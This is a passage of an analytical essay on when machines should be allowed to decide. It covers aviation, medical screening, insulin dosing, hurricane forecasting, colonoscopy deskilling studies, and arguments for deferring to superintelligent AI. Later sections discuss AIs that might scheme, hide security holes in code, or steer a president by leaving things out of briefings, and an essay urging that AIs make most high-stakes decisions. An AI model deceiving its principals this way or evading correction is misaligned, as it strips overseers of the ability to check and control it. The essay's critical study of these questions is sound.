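| Arrangement | The machine's advantage | Who set the goal | How people tested it | What happens at its limits | Who answers |
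|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Speed, and coordination with the other aircraft | Aviation regulators | Simulated encounters and accident investigations | The pilot refuses if complying would endanger the aircraft | Regulators, airlines and air traffic services |
| Diabetic eye screening | It is where the patients are | The maker, with the FDA's authorisation | A trial with full results for 819 people | It gives no result if it can't use the photographs | Mainly the maker, if it accepts liability |
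| MASAI | Sorting scans by risk | The researchers and the screening programme | A randomised trial of 105,934 women | A radiologist still reads the scan | The radiologist and the programme |
| Insulin dosing | Frequent attention | The clinician, for each patient | Software and usability tests | The app locks and sends the patient to a doctor | The clinician for the plan, the company for the software |
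| Hurricane tracks | More accurate tracks | The center | Scoring of every forecast after the storm | Forecasters discount it | The center |

Superior knowledge explains little about which machines are allowed to decide. The insulin app sets doses even though it has no advantage in knowledge, while the hurricane model makes no decisions despite having the clearest advantage over the people it advises.

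### What a machine needs before it can decide

A narrow, tested domain seems necessary before a machine is allowed to decide. Each of the four machines that decide something answers one kind of question and has been tested on it. The test has to cover the step that people hand over. MASAI is good evidence for letting AI choose how many radiologists read a scan, but not for letting AI read the scan alone. UpDoc's tests are evidence that it carries out a clinician's plan correctly, but they don't show whether the plan is good.

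An agreed goal is necessary too. An adviser can be allowed to decide within a limited context despite some difference in aims, but somebody with the right to define success still has to do so. This is easy when two crews both want to avoid a collision. It is harder in breast screening, where the cut-off for having two radiologists read a scan instead of one trades their time against missed cancers. The women being screened didn't choose that cut-off, but a public programme can publish and change it.

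Outcomes have to be checkable, though not quickly or in every case. The MASAI trial needed two years to count interval cancers, and it could not show how many of the extra cancers mattered. A machine can still be allowed to decide despite that kind of delay, as long as somebody keeps counting. If nobody could ever find out how a group of decisions had turned out, a system that got worse would keep making them.

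Machines that decide need exits, conditions under which they stop deciding, because each has been tested only in a limited domain. The useful exits are written down beforehand, like UpDoc's lock or the rule for photographs that the eye system can't use. Überlingen is a reason to be wary of a general freedom to override. The pilots already had that freedom in practice, and the collision was possible only because one crew used it and the other didn't. Where nothing needs coordinating, a general override does less damage, but most people are poor at knowing when to use one.

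Someone must be answerable for a machine's decisions, even though this does not affect the machine's accuracy. A patient who loses his sight after a wrong result is owed an explanation, and perhaps compensation. Someone must also have the power to switch the system off. After the Überlingen mid-air collision, investigators could fault the air traffic service, and ICAO could change the rule.

Time pressure strengthens the case for delegating a decision to a machine, but it isn't required. Nobody needs to classify a retina in 20 seconds, for example. Time pressure matters because it prevents a person from hearing the machine's output and then choosing, which is the usual alternative to delegating. Pilots may have too little time to do this, while in Sweden the obstacle is radiologists' workload, and for insulin no clinician looks at the readings every few days. Delegation therefore requires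 that the burden of asking a person first outweighs the benefit, and a shortage of time is just the most obvious way for that to happen.

Telling people what to do can make their later decisions worse. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players play full games in which an AI sometimes revealed the best move at a critical moment, or only warned them that the moment was critical. Revealing the move helped most at the time, but players then made more mistakes on the moves that followed. A warning alone improved those later moves and gave strong players over 70 percent of the benefit of being given the move. Instructions therefore suit decisions that stand alone, such as how to avoid a collision that will be over in a minute. The researchers name aviation as a case where acting fast matters more than reflection. A doctor managing an illness over months is more like the chess player,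 making a series of connected decisions.

### The case that fits badly

The hurricane center is the awkward case because it meets the conditions for letting a machine decide. Track forecasting is a narrow domain, its outcomes are easier to check than those in the other cases, and a public agency answers for the result. The center could therefore let DeepMind's model set the track while forecasters concentrate on storm strength and warnings.

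The center's scientists give several reasons for not doing so. Wallace Hogsett, its science operations officer, argues in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that AI and physics-based models make different kinds of errors, so forecasters learn from having both. That is true, but whether using both improves the forecast depends on how much the errors overlap and how much weight each source gets. Suppose DeepMind's track is typically off by 70 miles and the rest of the guidance by 100 miles. If their errors were unrelated, a simple average would be off by about 61 miles. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), the average would be off by about 74 miles, which is worse than DeepMind alone. The best blend would then give DeepMind about 82 percent of the weight and be off by about 68 miles,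 only two miles better than DeepMind alone.

Hogsett also says the official forecast is the most skillful, surpassing any individual model. That was a fair summary of the years before DeepMind's model arrived, but the center's own report for 2025 shows that the model's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones at many lead times. The 2026 figures make the claim even harder to defend for forecasts four and five days ahead.

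Consistency is a better reason. The center wants its forecasts to be both accurate and steady, and a model that aims only at accuracy leaves out the second goal. The lead at five days also matters less than it seems to for official alerts, since the center issues watches only about 48 hours before dangerous winds or surge, though emergency managers start planning earlier. But software can be made steadier, for example with a simple rule that moves the forecast only part of the way towards each new run. The center could score that smoothed track against its official one for both accuracy and consistency. If forecasters do something cleverer than smoothing, as Franklin's reading of Lowell suggests, the official track would score better. If it doesn't, the center would have little reason left to adjust the track by hand.

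## Growing dependence, and advantages in every domain

If the hurricane center let DeepMind's model set the track, its forecasters would stop drawing tracks themselves. Delegating could be the right decision when the center made it, because the model is more accurate and everyone can see where a storm goes. Ten years later, though, few forecasters might be able to spot an error in a track, which would weaken the justification for delegating.

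When a clinician loses skill by relying on a system, the loss is easy to miss because the usual test for following the system becomes easier to pass. On Raz's theory, she should follow it if she would do better that way than by judging for herself. Suppose she is right about 80 moles in 100 when her clinic adopts a system that is right about 90. She stops practising and falls to 65. The clinic's patients and cameras change over the same years, and the system falls to 75. It is still right about ten more moles in 100 than she is, so by Raz's test she should still follow it, but patients now get worse decisions than they did when she worked alone. To detect this, the clinic would have to compare the system's accuracy with what hers would have been if she had kept practising.

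### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Most of the evidence on whether doctors lose skill this way is about colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Software can now draw a box on the screen around anything suspicious, and the doctor still decides what to do about it. In 20 randomised trials, the software raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average.

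Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the software came on automatically on some dates and not on others, so doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The data are compatible with a drop of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

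With the software on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. That was about three points higher than their unaided rate in the same period, but three points lower than their own earlier rate, although the second gap could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit in earlier trials arose because the trials compared AI-assisted examinations with unaided ones by doctors whom AI had already made worse. If so, a hospital that measures a system's advantage after adopting it will tend to overstate what the system adds.

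The study can't show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to work through waiting lists, doing 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if part of those centres' lead had been luck. Doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, in roughly six per 100 examinations.

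A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then to 36.3 percent without it. After the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations, that last rate was about the same as the rate before AI.

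The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations on days between those when they used AI, whereas the Norwegians did theirs after they had stopped using the software. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may be temporary. Perhaps they still knew how to find adenomas but looked less hard during a period when they often had help. But the Norwegian result is not very reassuring. The software never improved the experienced doctors' results, so they had little to become dependent on. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of experience by the last phase, and what they learned in that time could hide a loss of skill.

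*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports that at a Japanese hospital that put AI in half its endoscopy rooms for three years, detection in examinations without AI did not decline. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the same group writes that studies of lost skill differ too much in length, patients and method to settle the matter. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though it covered only six doctors. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the evidence as inconsistent and adds that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software prevents cancers, which is the purpose of looking for adenomas.

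### How lost skill hides a system's faults

Even a modest loss of skill can make it harder for a clinician to check a system. She is justified in relying on it only while she has no good reason to doubt it, and some reasons for doubt are visible only to someone who can judge the cases herself. For instance, she can't notice recurring errors if she no longer knows what the right answers look like.

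Suppose a hospital watches for trouble by having a clinician judge some cases without seeing the system's output, and counts how often the two disagree. Each case has a yes-or-no answer. The system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the clinician is right in a share *h*, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, and the share of cases where that happens is

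*eh* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *h*)

If the system's error rate *e* rises, the rate of disagreement rises by only (2*h* − 1) times as much. The table shows what the hospital would see if the error rate doubled from 10 to 20 percent. The last column gives roughly how many cases the clinician must judge for the hospital to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the change, if it accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

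| Clinician is right | Disagreements before | Disagreements after | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | 23% | 105 |
| 80% | 26% | 32% | 345 |
| 60% | 42% | 44% | 3,800 |

If a clinician were right only half the time, comparing her judgments with the system's would reveal nothing about its faults, however many cases she judged. If she has spent years learning from the system's outputs, her mistakes will also tend to match its mistakes, which makes its faults even harder to detect. Lange lists self-reinforcing authority among the worries about AI, and this is one way it could arise. The more she relies on the system, the fewer faults she finds in it, and its apparently clean record gives her a reason to rely on it more.

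Dependence on an AI also leads people to make the same mistakes. An expert commenting on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre said that some people will ask who cares, as long as doctors find more cancer, and others will answer that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

Suppose each doctor misses 20 percent of melanomas, independently of other doctors, and a system misses 10 percent. A patient who has one examination is better off with the system. If she sees doctors at two clinics, the chance that both miss her cancer is only 4 percent. But if both clinics rely on the same system and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is still 10 percent. The second opinion no longer helps her, even though each clinic has become more accurate.

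The forum post *Dangers of deference* similarly argues that people who adopt a view by deferring don't have the detailed reasons behind it, so they can't revise it properly when new evidence arrives. In a group where many people defer, members can also count the same opinion several times. When doctors share a mistake because they use the same software, a single correction fixes it everywhere, which is faster than retraining every doctor. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and people often notice mistakes because two doctors disagree.

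### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills are worth losing. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter gives the example of examining a patient's heart and lungs without a stethoscope, which eighteenth-century doctors had to do and many doctors today would struggle with. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, thinks AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision. An algorithm's performance can get worse as the world changes after its training.

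Wachter and Ahmad could both be right. A profession can give up a skill if nobody needs it to check the tool or to cope when the tool fails. Doctors can tell that a stethoscope works without practising listening with an ear against the chest, but some of them may have to keep finding adenomas without AI, if that is how anyone will discover that the software has started to miss them. In a survey described in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), 77 percent of American physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist, hopes this awareness will make people think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to outsource.

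Lange expects users to lose less expertise if they weigh a system's output instead of simply adopting it. The colonoscopy software is a hard case for this view. Judging a spot that software has marked is a different skill from finding it, and the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they judged every marked spot themselves.

Pilots already have special training to keep up their skills in the age of the autopilot, but unaided practice may not be enough for doctors. The Polish doctors did 648 of the 1,382 examinations in the second period without the software, so if AI did cause the fall, that much practice did not prevent it. Practice may work better when doctors find out what they missed, for example by reviewing recordings of old examinations with known results. A mole clinic could give clinicians this feedback without harming anyone. The clinician would record her verdict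 on one mole in 20 before seeing the system's, the system's verdict would still count, and laboratory results would later show which verdict was right. The same sample would also test the system.

### A machine that knows more about almost everything

A doctor who defers to a classifier about moles still knows more than it does about the rest of medicine. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an AI that far outperforms people in practically every field, which he calls a superintelligence. He writes that its beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, and concludes, "We should therefore defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible." The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* presents this as a rule of thumb.

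The principle concerns what the machine believes, but people would have only what it told them. Suppose a superintelligence always knows whether a claim is true, and you are 90 percent sure that it is honest. If it is dishonest, it will assert the claim whether or not it is true. Its assertion is therefore ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If you initially gave the claim a 1 percent chance of being true, you should now give it about 9 percent. Perfect knowledge doesn't remove the doubt about honesty, and that doubt matters most for surprising claims, where a superior mind would have the most to teach.

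Bostrom also takes shared goals for granted at this point in the book. He supposes that people have learned how to give an AI any goal they choose, and asks which goal to give it. They could tell it to work out what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, instead of giving it a moral theory that may turn out to be wrong. Bostrom discusses a proposal of this kind from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted it to leave humanity in charge of its own destiny. Bostrom notes that people might resent being supervised even by a perfectly benevolent machine.

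### The case for handing over most decisions

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. The essay argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. It says they could be more virtuous than people, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution did not, and that they will be far more intelligent. They can also decide quickly, which may be necessary if technology starts changing too fast for people to keep up.

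The essay's other main claim is that these AIs should reason about morality and change their values when they find good arguments. Nearly every past society did terrible things that it considered normal, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that we neglect the suffering of wild animals, and that our descendants may neglect conscious digital minds, which could vastly outnumber humans.

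People could instead consult the AIs and then decide for themselves. In the formal theory, someone who does this can expect to do at least as well as by delegating, but only if she uses the advice well. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people wouldn't, and compares giving them a veto to letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. People also ignore moral advice they dislike. For example, many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. They would tend to ignore the advice they most needed, because they have already made the moral changes that came easily.

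The comparison with Carlsen depends on anyone being able to see who won the game. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs do philosophy better than the best humans, and testing AIs at lower stakes first, perhaps by having them run a company. A company's profits would be evidence of business sense, and philosophers' approval would be evidence that the AIs argue in ways philosophers admire. Neither would be much evidence that the AIs are right about what we owe to wild animals. But nobody tests human leaders on ethics either, and a person who trusts an elected president with a war has accepted a weaker check than these tests.

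The essay's conditions also include strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, or secretly working towards goals of their own, and a period in which people decide in consultation with them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives similar conditions. It defines deferring as having AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions, which is really delegation. The AIs must not be scheming, and must be wise and competent even on work that people can't easily check. They should also remain corrigible, or open to correction by some group of people, and leave humans the long-run decisions about values, which are the ones Bentham's Bulldog most wants AIs to make.

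### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

In a draft published for comment in March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, distinguished handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put an AI in a position to do them serious harm if it chose to. They hand over decisions when the AI makes choices itself, or when they approve whatever it recommends. A company whose engineers decide exactly what to build but let AI write the code has handed over trust, because the AI could have hidden a security hole. A clinic that lets software adjust doses within tight limits has handed over some decisions but much less trust.

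Kokotajlo compares the problem to hiring a chief executive. A board might be sure that a candidate would never lie and would leave if told to, and still not hire her because she is more willing to take risks than they are. He expects the people in charge of AI to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. One commenter found the idea of handing over trust hard to pin down. By this definition, shareholders have handed over trust to their workers, who could take everything if they acted together. The commenter would rather ask how much oversight remains, and whether power lies with one AI or with several that compete. Several competing AIs would also be less likely to make the same mistake at once.

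Another commenter imagined a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI's briefings, and thought this would look a lot like handing over the decisions in disguise. The point seems right if the president has no other source. He would be choosing among the briefing's options using the briefing's facts, and an AI that knew him well could steer him to almost any choice by leaving things out. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way about lenders who draw strongly on SCHUFA's credit scores. Presidents have always relied on briefings, but they have had several agencies that disagree with each other, and newspapers too.

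Someone who defers on the facts in one domain still contributes to the decision. The clinician takes the probability of melanoma from the system and asks the patient whether he wants an operation. A president who took every fact from one adviser would contribute only his values, and if he deferred on those too, he would just be signing what the adviser had decided.

### What a general advantage repairs

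A general advantage strengthens the early steps of the argument from accuracy to authority. The step from accuracy to belief fails when a question lies outside the tested domain or when the person knows something the system doesn't, and both should happen less often as the system's knowledge widens. The step from belief to action fails when something outside the domain matters, and almost nothing is outside the domain of a system that knows about everything. Such a system would still have to learn from the patient what he wants.

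Breadth also makes some premises harder to support. A hospital can test a classifier on 10,000 old moles with known diagnoses, but nobody has a comparable set of wars or constitutions with known right answers. People would have to trust the AI on questions they can't check because it did well on ones they can, as Bell's scientist did with his literature summary. Handing over every decision, unlike handing over a single task, also requires an adviser whose aims match one's own almost perfectly. So although a broader domain makes it easier to accept that the AI knows more, it makes it harder to accept that the AI's aims are close enough to ours.

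Knowing more in every domain does not strengthen the step from action to authority. Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", applies as much to an adviser who knows everything as to one who knows about moles. Bentham's Bulldog replies that democratic participation may matter only because of its results, and that the interests of billions of future minds would outweigh it anyway. Many reasonable people reject this moral claim. They might be wrong, but an AI's superior knowledge doesn't make the claim acceptable to them.

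The essay's own suggestions for how AIs might come to power also don't depend on AIs knowing best. One is to give digital minds political rights. They would then be numerous enough to win most votes, and they would have authority as citizens, as human voters do even when they know very little. Another is a deal in which rival groups agree to let AIs decide, each expecting the AIs to side with it. In that case the authority would come from consent.

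### Taking authority back

Bakunin would follow a specialist's directions only while he was free to stop. Many rules on medical AI protect this freedom. In February 2026 Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine approved a resolution that requires human supervision, leaves the final decision with the doctor and forbids anyone to punish a doctor for rejecting an algorithm's advice. GZH's *A mão que sabia ver e desaprendeu* (2026) welcomes the resolution but objects that it gives doctors only the right to disagree with a machine. Doctors gain the competence to disagree through practice, which the machine spares them.

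Still, people can sometimes take back authority that they could not exercise well. Voters can remove a government even if they could not run the country, because they feel the results, the opposition has good reason to publicise failures, and another party is ready to take over. A hospital with no staff left who can judge moles well could also drop a failing system, provided that it gets laboratory results independently of that system and can buy another one or hire staff from elsewhere.

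These conditions are harder to meet with an AI that knows more than people do about everything. The same system might compile the statistics, write the news and advise on its own replacement. Bentham's Bulldog proposes requiring AIs from several companies to agree before a plan goes ahead. This helps only to the extent that the AIs' mistakes and aims are independent. The essay also suggests that, if the handover comes early, there should be a legal process, like a constitutional convention, through which people could take back control. But the convention would be a formality unless the delegates could judge the AIs' performance without relying on the AIs themselves.

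Waiting normally leaves the choice open, although Bentham's Bulldog points out that leaving people in charge can also be irreversible, since they have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that the AIs would govern well. Let *c* be the loss from waiting ten years if they would, and *L* the loss from a permanent handover if they would not. Waiting is better when 0.1 × *L* is more than 0.9 × *c*, or when a bad handover would do over nine times as much harm as the delay. But this assumes that ten years of waiting would show whether the AIs would govern well. If people let their own judgment decline during those years, they will suffer the delay and learn very little.
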